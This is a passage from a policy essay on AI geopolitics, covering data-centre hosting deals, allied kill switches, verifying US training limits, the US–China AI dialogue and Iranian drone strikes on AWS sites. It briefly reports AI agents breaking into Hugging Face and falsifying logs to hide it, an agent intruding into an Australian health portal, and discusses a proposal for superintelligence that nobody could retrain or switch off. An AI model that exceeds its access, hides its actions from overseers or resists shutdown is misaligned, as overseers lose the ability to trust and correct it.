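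The order did not last long, and outside pressure may have helped end it. More than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts wrote an open letter against it, and Anthropic negotiated with the government and added safeguards to Fable 5. Nobody outside the administration can say which of these mattered. Foreign governments still noticed their dependence. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, point to a plan published a week after the order ended, in which the European Commission concedes that others mostly develop the most advanced AI and often use opaque processes to decide who gets it. A senior Emirati official told Axios that trusted partners should help set the controls rather than have them imposed.

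### Access in exchange for sites

Leicht thinks hosting could protect countries from this kind of treatment. If part of an AI developer's business is in a country, the government there can make it expensive for the developer to break a promise. In *Cut Off*, written a month before the June order, he proposes offering American companies cheap energy or a fast connection in return for a contract that guarantees access to their best models. If a company broke the contract, the host would cut the power, leaving the company with an idle building. If the US government forced the company to break it, companies that had invested in these sites would lobby for the decision to be reversed.

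He has since told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that hosts should ask for "access parity", under which models sold in the United States would go on sale in the host country too. He thinks hosts should make these deals with developers rather than with the American government, because the government tends to bring unrelated disputes into its agreements. A technology agreement between Britain and the United States ran into trouble in December 2025 when American negotiators brought up food safety standards. OpenAI later backed away from its planned British site, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

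Access parity would not have covered the worst of the June dispute. Leicht argues that the ban on Fable 5 did not violate parity because Americans lost access too. The later stage was discriminatory, since trusted American firms could use Mythos 5 and allied firms could not, but Mythos was never on general sale. For restricted models like Mythos, he expects security cooperation to matter more than data centres. A South Korean company would have to meet American security standards and show that it had no troubling ties to China.

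A contract may also fail just when the host needs it. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) advises lawyers to review clauses on export controls and events outside a company's control. If such a clause excuses a company for obeying its own government, a court may find no breach. The host could still cut the power, but that would look more like punishing a company for obeying the law than enforcing a contract.

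Hosts have obtained little so far. Leicht says the UAE could ask for hardly anything because it was already struggling to get permission to import the chips. A planned OpenAI site in Norway began to involve such an exchange, but OpenAI partly withdrew and Microsoft took over much of the project. Leicht thinks a developer would probably grant access parity to a country that could build a gigawatt of capacity in one to two years. According to the Carnegie estimates, however, the UAE is the only host that typically gets even a 100 MW site running in under two years.

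By Vernon's argument, the UAE's bargaining position should improve once the chips arrive and weaken when they need replacing. Washington has partly protected itself by making the main Emirati companies' permission to buy chips expire in April 2027. The UAE also has large investments in the United States and relies on American help against Iran. Each government could hurt the other badly, so both have reason to avoid sudden demands.

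### The Forethought plan

A 2026 essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, makes data centres part of a much more ambitious plan for "middle powers", countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea that matter to AI but do not lead it. The author expects American companies to develop superintelligence and the United States to become so strong that it no longer needs allies, and therefore argues that middle powers should use their leverage while they still have it.

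Under the first part of the plan, middle powers would secure access to the best models by several means at once. They would host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access, buy shares in AI companies and support American foreign policy. They would also build ties with China, so that they could credibly threaten to send their chips and chipmaking equipment there if Washington cut them off. The author admits that this is far outside what governments now consider acceptable. Hosting would also benefit the AI companies, because a developer with sites in several countries is harder for its own government to bully. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had moved to bar its contractors from working with Anthropic after the company resisted some military and surveillance uses of its models.

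The second part is a fallback in case the United States pulls ahead anyway. Middle powers would insist that developers train superintelligence to refuse to help any country crush another. This would bind Washington only if no American government could retrain the system, replace it or switch it off. The paper acknowledges that this would mean handing permanent power to an AI, which Americans might well consider insane, and that verifying the arrangement would be extremely hard.

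The strength of a host state's threat to turn to China depends on what China offers. ORF Middle East, a research institute, judges that Chinese models are already good enough for most business tasks and much cheaper. Developers have published the weights of many Chinese models, so users can keep running them even if relations with Beijing worsen. But these models are no substitute for a model like Mythos, and China may restrict access to its best systems. According to Business Standard's *AI export curbs blur the line between security and mercantilism*, officials in Beijing have met technology companies to discuss export bans on China's top models. A middle power could switch to Chinese models more easily for customer service than for national defence.

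### Kill switches

Forethought also discusses an idea from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Allies would agree to keep supplying chips to the United States in return for access to AI. To deter Washington from breaking the deal once it had superintelligence, the allies would hold switches that could destroy American data centres, including those outside their own territory.

A kill switch held by the allies makes the American promise not to cut them off more credible, because breaking it could be ruinous. Suppose the United States would gain 10 by cutting off its allies and lose 100 if they used the switch. It should keep its promise if it thinks the chance that they would use it is above 10 per cent. The threat can therefore work even if the allies might not carry it out. This matters because destroying the data centres would also wreck their own economies and ruin their relations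 with the country that defends them.

But a shutdown switch can also be triggered by error or sabotage. Suppose five allies each have a switch that can shut down the whole network. If each would use it with a probability of 10 per cent, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 41 per cent, which is a strong deterrent. If each switch also has a 1 per cent chance every year of being triggered by error or sabotage, the network has about a 40 per cent chance of being lost within ten years. Requiring two or three allies to act together would lower both probabilities.

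Giving allies switches that can shut down the data centres would probably make crises less stable. China could disable American AI in a crisis by breaking into an allied switch or by convincing an ally that Washington had betrayed it, and either would be easier than a missile strike. Knowing this, Americans would want to remove the switches before a crisis began. They would also want to remove them just before superintelligence arrived, when the allies would need them most. If allies saw Americans preparing to remove the switches, they would have to use them or lose them.

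Leicht suggests that a host could threaten to cut off the electricity, which is a much smaller threat. It would affect only sites on the host's land, and the host could restore the power the next day if it had made a mistake. Washington is also more likely to believe this threat, because carrying it out would harm the host less.

### Whether sharing would calm the rivalry

In the crude model from earlier, sharing the benefits of AI makes a rival less likely to attack only if it expects a share. The deals Leicht and Forethought describe would share benefits between the United States and the host states. If Japan gets the best American models on equal terms, China will face two well-equipped opponents where it might have faced one, and it may become more afraid of falling behind.

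Hosts could still help China indirectly. Many of them trade heavily with it and would suffer in a war, so they might use their influence to argue for restraint or slower development. Forethought lists pressure for a slowdown among the advantages of stronger middle powers, along with the protection they offer if American democracy fails. It also warns that a world with more strong states may be more prone to war and racing, and less able to control dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. The author assigns no weights to these points and, as a British resident, admits to being biased.

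Allies sometimes refuse Washington in wartime. In March 2003 Turkey's parliament voted not to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkish soil, even though Turkey was a NATO member and Washington had offered billions of dollars in aid. The United States invaded from Kuwait instead. A host that closed a data centre in a crisis might slow Washington down, but only if no other site could do the work.

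A host state's ability to refuse also gives China a new way to apply pressure. China could threaten South Korean trade until Seoul restricted what a site in South Korea did for the American armed forces. This is less dangerous than a missile strike on the site, but if Washington expected Seoul to give in, it would have a reason to act early, while it could still use the site.

Realignment could be even more dangerous. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute and China has 15 per cent. If host states with another 5 per cent side with the United States, the American advantage is 80 to 15, or about 5.3 to one. If they switched to China, it would fall to 75 to 20, or 3.75 to one, perhaps within weeks. In Fearon's model, sudden shifts like this tempt the declining side, in this case the United States, to act first. It could cut off updates and spare parts, or sabotage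 the sites. A host's threat to switch sides is therefore most useful when its departure would matter a great deal, which is also when the United States has the most reason to prevent it by force.

Leverage is safest when each host has a small share of data-centre capacity and the penalties are modest and set by contract in advance. A government that can raise a company's taxes or cut its power for withholding a promised model has a useful threat, but not one so serious that anyone needs to use force to head it off. However, such limited leverage mostly affects how companies treat the host's businesses, which China has little reason to care about.

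### Keeping vital work at home

The US government can anticipate this leverage. If hosts can extract concessions from American companies, the sensible response is to send them only work that other sites could take over. SWIFT did something similar after the US Treasury's use of its Virginia data centre became public, when it rearranged its network so that messages between European banks stayed in Europe.

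The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, since abandoned, would have limited some hosts' leverage. It would have barred a company from placing more than 7 per cent of its AI computing power in any one country outside the group of closest allies, so such a host probably could not have stopped the company's most important work. The cap did not apply to close allies such as Britain and Japan, which could have gained much more leverage. President Trump's proposed tax on building abroad would go further by reducing the number of hosts.

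Leicht replies that companies see this differently from Washington. Any government can shut down data centres on its territory, and after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, an American developer may think it risky to have all its data centres under one government. For this reason, he would like a sizeable minority of American developers' computing power to be in allied democracies. He also warns allies not to present this as taking AI companies away from the United States, because the administration would quickly retaliate. It could restrict a developer's access to computing power there, where nearly all of the largest clusters are.

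Both views imply a similar division between work done abroad and work kept in the United States. Companies will spread their services for customers across several countries if it is quick and profitable, and Washington will probably let them. It will resist letting them train the newest models or do military work abroad, particularly in countries it does not fully trust. A host can therefore make AI more expensive for a few weeks and demand fair treatment for its businesses. It will find it much harder to bargain over what AI the United States builds next or how Washington uses it against China.

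## Monitoring American commitments

A host with little say over what the United States builds may still be able to see what runs on its own land. The forum questioner expected this to make American promises harder to break, whether allies spied on the sites or monitored them by agreement. He did not say which promises he meant, and a host can check some much more easily than others. Four kinds matter here:

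- A training limit, under which developers train no model with more than an agreed number of calculations.
- Required tests, which developers must run on each new model before they release it widely.
- A ban on certain uses, such as mass surveillance or attacks that no human has approved.
- A pause, during which developers stop training more capable models.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats all of these as rules about models, data and code. An inspector has to find out which model, data and code ran on the chips, then check them against the rule. The paper covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. That scope suits training limits and pauses, but a banned use may need only a few chips and so go undetected.

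A government or company can cheat by lying about what a known site did, declaring forbidden work and hoping nobody notices that it breaks the rule, running a secret job at a known site, or building a secret site. A sensible cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to detect, so the system is only as strong as its weakest check.

### What a host can see

The table lists methods from least to most intrusive. It covers only what a host can check at a site on its own territory.

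| What the host sees | Training limit | Required tests | Banned uses | Pause | Ready in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | At small sites | No | No | Only if the whole site stops | Yes |
| Chip counts | At small sites | No | No | No | Yes |
| Network traffic | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Mostly proposed |
| Staff interviews | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, but of unknown reliability |
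| Operator records | If they are true | If they are true | Partly | If they are true | Partly |
| Technical proofs | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly proposed |

The local grid operator knows how much electricity a site uses, and satellites can spot its cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) judges that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts (enough to run some 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100) but may miss smaller ones.

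A site's power use limits how much training it can do. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak speed does about 3 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so a 10 MW site with about 10,000 of them could do about 3 × 10²⁵. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. A host could be sure that the 10 MW site had not passed that limit in three months. A 100 MW site could pass it in 29 days, and the host could not tell from the electricity meter whether it had, because chips that answer customers' queries also use a lot of power.

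Newer chips do more work per watt, so the host also needs to know which chips a site holds and how many. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a 2026 survey of ways to enforce American export rules, suggests that the same methods could later support international agreements. The survey rates inspection by video link as relatively established but relatively invasive. It rates the timing check described earlier, which locates a chip by how quickly it replies, as novel but not invasive. A chip count can enforce a cap on a site's size, but it can't help verify commitments about tests or uses because it doesn't show what the chips are doing.

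Network traffic gives some idea of whether a data centre is training models or serving customers. A site that serves millions of customers exchanges data steadily with the outside world, while a training run can keep nearly all its traffic inside the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of all traffic between a data centre and the outside world, which inspectors could later compare with what the operator claims to have run. Baker and colleagues would go further and put recording devices between the servers, where they could sample the data that chips exchange during training. Neither arrangement would do much about banned uses unless the host could also read what customers asked and what the model answered, and no American military customer would allow that.

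Interviews and whistleblower programmes can reveal things that machines don't record. They need no new technology and can provide evidence about any of the four promises. They are more likely to expose a breach when more people know about it. If 50 people know and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. If only five know, it is 10 per cent. A host can most easily interview technicians at the site, who may know which racks are busy but not what a team in San Francisco is training on them.

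Data-centre operators keep records of who used which chips and for how long. Belfield proposes that auditors receive detailed but anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres and send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be working on an undeclared run. Records could also show that a developer ran a required safety test, but their reliability depends on who writes them, which may be an AI system. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 tried to hide their actions by falsifying logs.

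Technical proofs are meant to remove the need to trust the operator. In one approach, the chip signs a certificate saying which code and data produced a model. In another, inspectors repeat random segments of a declared training run on their own chips and check whether the results nearly match. If one segment in a hundred is false, repeating 50 segments gives a 39 per cent chance of finding a false one, and repeating 300 gives 95 per cent. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might fake results that pass this check without doing the training, so inspectors would need further tests.

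Some of the technology needed for this monitoring already exists. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced chips with Confidential Computing, a feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data without either seeing the other's. The British government's AI Security Institute has used it to test a model in a pilot with Anthropic. But the security features in today's chips have a poor record. In 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this type. Many hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

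*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that governments could send inspectors into data centres now, but cites an assessment that audits able to defeat active deception are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". An ally could therefore count the chips in a data centre in Finland this year, but could not yet prove to a sceptic what they had computed.

### The coverage problem

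Even with perfect monitoring methods, a host country can check only its own site, while most of the commitments cover everything the United States does. Suppose American companies have 100 units of compute, 75 at home and 25 abroad, and a run that would break the training limit needs 5. Allies monitor every foreign site, but nobody monitors the domestic ones. A company that intends to break the limit will do so at home, where it has no chance of being caught. The chance would be 25 per cent only if the company chose its site at random, in proportion to compute.

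Let H be the compute at home, w the share of it that inspectors watch, and r the amount the forbidden run needs. The run can hide at home if

r ≤ H(1 − w)

so monitoring stops it only when w > 1 − r/H. With H at 75 and r at 5, inspectors have to watch more than 93.3 per cent of home compute. Allies still have to watch the foreign sites, because the run could otherwise move there, but that achieves nothing until home coverage is almost complete.

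A shortage of compute at home usually wouldn't push a company's forbidden work abroad, where allies could see it. The company could move ordinary work, such as answering customers' queries, to the watched foreign sites and use the freed chips at home for the forbidden work. The foreign sites would then make cheating easier. The shortage would push forbidden work abroad only if the work filling the home sites could not move, perhaps because it is secret, or if the forbidden run were too big for all the home sites together.

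| Case | Home compute | Watched at home | Home work that cannot move | Room to hide | Forbidden run | Can it hide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allies watch only foreign sites | 75 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 5 | Yes |
| Inspectors also watch most home sites | 75 | 60 | 0 | 15 | 5 | Yes |
| Inspectors watch nearly all home sites | 75 | 71 | 0 | 4 | 5 | No |
| Foreign sites only, home full of secret work | 75 | 0 | 72 | 3 | 5 | No |
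| Foreign sites only, enormous run | 75 | 0 | 0 | 75 | 80 | No |

In the fourth case, the company could still make room by cancelling two units of its secret work, so monitoring would make cheating harder but wouldn't prevent it. Neither of the last two cases closely resembles the United States in late 2026, where the domestic share of new compute has been rising.

Some computing has to happen in the host country for reasons unrelated to monitoring. If the law requires Finnish health records to stay in Finland, an American company that has promised not to train on them could break that promise only by training in Finland or by illegally moving the records abroad. Finland can watch for training within its borders without knowing what the company does at its data centres in Virginia.

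Required tests are also easier to check from abroad, because companies serve copies of the same model from many places. A host could demand that the model running on its land have exactly the same weights as the version that independent testers approved. If the developer serves that version everywhere, one host's check protects everyone. The same check would help with the access deals that Leicht proposes. A country could confirm that it was getting the promised model, but not that the developer had no better model at home.

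Coverage also gets harder to maintain. By the figures given earlier, world compute grows 3.3 times a year and the compute needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. If a dangerous model takes 5 per cent of American compute to train today, it will take about 0.5 per cent a year later. Inspectors would then have to watch 99.3 per cent of home compute, up from 93.3 per cent. Baker and colleagues accept that no one can police a fixed level of ability forever. They see verification as a way to monitor the newest models while other countries prepare defences.

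Inspectors would also have to find all the sites, and no one has a complete list. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located the facilities holding only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could keep track of new chips because so few factories make them. But they expect that finding existing chips at hidden sites will be the first task to become impossible as dangerous training runs get smaller. American companies' chips are among the easier to trace, so for the United States the larger obstacle is getting permission to inspect them.

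### Inspection and espionage

Spying and agreed monitoring differ in what a government can do with the findings. Under agreed monitoring, both sides have defined a breach beforehand, and an inspector who finds one can publish the evidence. A government that learns of a breach from a recruited technician may have to stay silent to protect the technician. Baker and colleagues include intelligence work among their monitoring methods because it has a long history and one state can do it alone, but they note that other countries find the results harder to verify.

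Spying can also make the coverage problem worse, because American officials who think an ally is secretly watching a site can move sensitive work home. Under an agreement, moving that work might itself be a breach, or at least something the United States had to declare. Allies can negotiate access even to a secret base, as Australia has done at Pine Gap.

The United States also has a good reason to limit the access it agrees to give allies, because the evidence that would reassure them most is also what a thief would most want. Under the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, developers would declare their model weights, training data and code, which are their most valuable secrets. On the rough figures used earlier, an extra 8 percentage points of risk that China steals the best model would cancel the benefit of the extra capacity abroad. Each inspector and recording device adds to that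 risk. Even if the ally intends no harm, Chinese intelligence could recruit one of its inspectors or break into its files.

A monitoring scheme can limit what information leaves the building. The ally could supply and guard a small cluster of its own chips, on which both sides run the tests, while the American company controls every cable and every person going out. Only a verdict such as "pass" or "fail" would leave. If a model's weights took up a terabyte and the monitoring equipment could send out one megabyte a day, copying the weights through it would take about 2,700 years. Human inspectors are harder to limit, because a good engineer can read a page of code and remember the idea after leaving.

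Either side could also hide a spying or sabotage tool in a recording device. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest making the devices identical, with simple, openly published designs. Both sides would scan the devices and take apart a random sample. Some proposals go beyond monitoring and call for chips that block forbidden work. Such chips would carry some of the same dangers as kill switches.

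This trade-off has prevented agreements before. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare largely because monitoring close enough to detect cheating often reveals enough to help an enemy. Nuclear inspectors deal with this problem partly by accepting an escort from the inspected country wherever they go. Inspectors would also find it harder to copy a warhead they had seen than an algorithm.

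### Would China believe an ally's report?

Monitoring can calm the rivalry with China only if China believes the results. Suppose China initially thinks the United States is equally likely to be keeping or breaking a training limit, and an ally then reports that the United States is complying. The ally will always report compliance if the United States is keeping the limit, but it will also do so if the United States is cheating and the ally either fails to notice or covers it up. If q is the probability that the ally reports compliance when the United States is cheating, China should put the probability of compliance at 1/(1 + q) after reading the report.

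The chance q depends on the ally's chance of noticing a breach, d, and its chance of covering up a breach it has noticed, k:

q = 1 − d(1 − k)

| Ally | Notices a breach (d) | Covers it up (k) | China's confidence after the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, but sees only foreign sites | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Sees nearly everything, very loyal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 52% |
| Sees a good deal, fairly independent | 0.6 | 0.2 | 66% |
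| Sees nearly everything, fairly independent | 0.9 | 0.2 | 78% |

If an ally can monitor only data centres outside the United States, even its honest reports cannot reassure China, because it would see nothing wrong if the United States were cheating at home. An ally with access to every site would hardly be more reassuring if it were loyal enough to the United States to cover up cheating.

Beijing has grounds to expect allied host countries to be loyal to Washington. Poland let the CIA run a secret prison on its territory in 2002 and 2003. Polish leaders denied it for years, even while the Council of Europe was investigating, and Aleksander Kwaśniewski, who was president when the prison operated, admitted it only in 2014. Poland wanted American protection against Russia, and Japan and South Korea, which face China and North Korea, have just as much reason to avoid embarrassing Washington.

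China would be much more likely to believe an ally that reported a breach, since reporting it would damage the ally's most important relationship. For the same reason, most allies would probably complain to Washington in private first. Private complaints might still be useful if they made American officials more careful, but China wouldn't see them.

A Gulf host's reports on American compliance might be more believable than a treaty ally's, since its closer ties with China give it less reason to hide an American breach. But those ties would also make Washington slower to let Emirati inspectors near its best models, and the UAE's need for American chips makes it less independent. It would be hard to find a host that both Washington and Beijing trust to do this monitoring.

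### Evidence China could check for itself

To learn more than it can from satellite images, China would need evidence that does not depend on an ally's honesty. Certificates signed by American chips would not satisfy China, because it would have to trust that Nvidia built the chips honestly and kept no copies of the secret keys. Washington would have the same worry about Huawei's chips. Separate monitoring devices look more promising, since engineers from both countries could design them together and inspect each one.

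Washington might let Chinese inspectors into a site in Finland sooner than into one in Virginia, especially if the Finnish site ran only older models. Inspections there would not solve the coverage problem, so nobody could rely on them to detect cheating, but they would let both sides try out methods that are still mostly untested. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for experts to try to defeat each method before governments rely on it, and a foreign site could be useful for both.

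Neutral inspectors could avoid the problem of loyalty. Belfield proposes an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency would build up to trial inspections of data centres, and countries that refused its safeguards would lose access to advanced chips. He thinks building such institutions could take decades. The IAEA is also an awkward model for monitoring American commitments, because states without nuclear weapons must accept its inspections, but the United States and China admit its inspectors only to civilian sites they have volunteered.

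Direct inspection between rivals has a better record. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia each to inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year. A similar agreement between the United States and China would have to include domestic sites in both countries. If each opened only its foreign sites, the United States would reveal much more than China, and neither would learn much about the other's most important work.

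Holding both countries to the same standard would also require more access to American compute than to Chinese compute. If China had 15 units of compute at home and a forbidden run needed 5, inspectors would have to watch more than two-thirds of China's compute to stop it. On the earlier figures, they would have to watch more than 93 per cent of America's. American negotiators might call that unfair, but Chinese negotiators could reply that a country with five times as much compute has more places to hide a run.

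Without evidence of this kind, neither side is likely to stop first. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* quotes Vice President Vance, who, when asked about pausing dangerous AI development, said he did not know, partly because China might not pause as well. An ally's report on American behaviour does not address that worry, which is about Chinese behaviour.

### The US–China dialogue

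After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents, but no talks on inspections. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official statements. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing called them the AI Dialogue. The difference does not matter in a press release, but a treaty would have to define what it covered.

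When the channel was announced, neither government had said which incidents would justify using it or what information each would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Such an exchange is relevant to required tests, but comparing methods would not show whether anyone uses them. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

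Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The Chinese account contained a general promise of greater cooperation on AI (NDTV, *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*). Neither government has explained how the understanding will work in practice (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

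A country that hosts a data centre is badly placed to check the most specific AI promise that the two leaders are reported to have made. A model that recommends targets may need only a few chips, which could sit inside a military base. Even if the model ran in an allied data centre in Osaka or Abu Dhabi, the evidence of whether a person had approved the strike would be in a command post, so access to the data centre would not reveal it.

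The incident channel has better prospects because warning a rival about an accident doesn't require either side to accept limits. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He thinks each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow.

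Host states could help with warnings, since they may be the first to notice an accident at an American site abroad. Australia, for example, has said that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal. But the channel Trump and Xi agreed on connects only Washington and Beijing. If an agent escaped from an American site in Finland and reached Chinese computers, Finnish officials would have to decide whether to warn China directly or leave that to the United States.

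## Data centres as targets in a crisis

The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on is for accidents, but Iran has already attacked American data centres on purpose. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began an offensive against Iran, Iranian drones hit two sites in the UAE owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Another drone came down near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

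### What Iran hit

Iran's drone strikes on AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE damaged buildings and interrupted their power, and water from the fire-suppression systems damaged more equipment. AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", clusters of data centres far enough apart that a fire or power cut should affect only one zone. The drones took two of the UAE's three zones offline on the same day. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that this disrupted banking, payments, ride-sharing and food delivery.

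An attack in April disrupted a second zone in Bahrain, and the whole AWS region there became unavailable. AWS expected repairs to take several months, but in September it announced it could not restore access to Bahrain or to one of the UAE zones, because the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). Most customers had moved their work or could restore it from backups, but *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some data was permanently lost. AWS has promised its next update on Bahrain in early 2027, so the outage there will probably last close to a year, if the region reopens at all.

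According to Brookings, Iran's state media said the Revolutionary Guard had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. The American armed forces use AWS for several purposes, including running an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but they have not disclosed whether the strikes affected them. Nobody has shown publicly that the Bahrain building was used for military work. In late March the Guard also published a list of 18 companies it might attack, including American technology firms and G42. The fact that it listed companies suggests that Iran cared more about who owned a site than what ran there.

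Iran targeted ordinary cloud sites rather than frontier clusters, and its stated aim was not to slow American AI development. The strikes are good evidence of how easily drones can disable a data centre and how slowly it recovers, but much weaker evidence about whether a state would attack one to win an AI race.

### What has changed at Stargate UAE

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was also a potential target. The video showed a map of the site, whose location had not been public. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed.

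Reuters, citing six unnamed people, reported on 11 September that the Emirati authorities were revising the plan for the whole five-gigawatt campus (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times). Four of the six expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre campus. Officials were also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, spare power and cooling systems, and underground halls. The most sensitive data, such as military data, might be stored inside mountains. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that the details were under continuous review.

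Later accounts differ. Tehran Times, an Iranian newspaper, presents the single campus as abandoned, in *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus*. A Colombian newspaper, in El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, still described one campus in October. The two can be reconciled, because the official plan stays in place until someone replaces it:

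- **Decided:** the first phase, the one-gigawatt Stargate UAE cluster, goes ahead at the original site, with some changes to protect it from the air.
- **Not decided, as far as anyone has reported:** where the other four gigawatts will go. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) described the dispersal plan in late October as not finalised, and an industry report in mid-November still had it under study.
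- **Running:** apparently nothing yet. The same industry report, which Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* summarises, expected the first 200 MW to start before the end of 2026, followed by 250 MW every quarter.

Those first 200 MW are 4 per cent of the planned total. At 250 MW a quarter, the rest would take nearly five years, so the UAE can still choose where to put almost all of the planned capacity.

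Iran's threats have so far affected how Gulf sites are designed more than whether they are built. Work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects has continued without broad stoppages, although insurance costs have risen sharply. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish governments and funds that give money, land or energy to AI companies aiding attacks on Iran. Tahir Gok, a consultant, had ranked the region ahead of Europe for growth at the start of the year, but told EnterpriseAM that he now wanted to wait and see.

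### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), give a different reason why a state might attack a data centre: to stop a rival from getting superintelligence first. They expect great powers to deter each other from trying. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes where the leading AI powers stand. Their argument needs four claims to be true:

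- A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival, whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it.
- States can detect a dangerous project in time.
- Sabotaging a project is easier than protecting it.
- Each state therefore gives up its own bid for dominance, because it expects the others to wreck it.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper, describes how a state could sabotage a rival's AI projects. It could start with spying and go on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. Open cyberattacks on a data centre or its power supply would be more serious, and missiles would be the last resort. To stop a crisis from escalating too quickly, the paper recommends that governments explain in advance which acts would provoke which responses. It also suggests building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people.

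The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts the second claim. Chips and buildings are visible but a poor guide to progress, and a better algorithm could produce a sudden jump that satellite images would not reveal. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on spies to fill this gap, since AI companies guard their secrets badly. But spies make mistakes. Suppose that 5 of every 100 projects a state watches are real bids for dominance, and that its spies recognise 90 per cent of these but also raise false alarms over 10 per cent of the others. On average, they will raise 4.5 true alarms and 9.5 false ones, so about two-thirds of the projects the state might attack would be harmless.

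David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries about where states would draw the line. If they wait until a project is obviously close to superintelligence, they may act too late, so he wants them to tie the threat to an earlier stage. An earlier line reduces that risk, but ordinary commercial work would cross it more often.

*Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) identifies another weakness in deterrence by sabotage, which is that sabotage only delays a project, while a nuclear war would destroy a country. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argue that deterrence has never needed perfect information or an exact red line, and that a delay is worth having if governments use it to negotiate. The Gulf strikes support their point about delay, because by September part of AWS's network had been down for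 more than six months, about as long as the estimated American lead in AI models.

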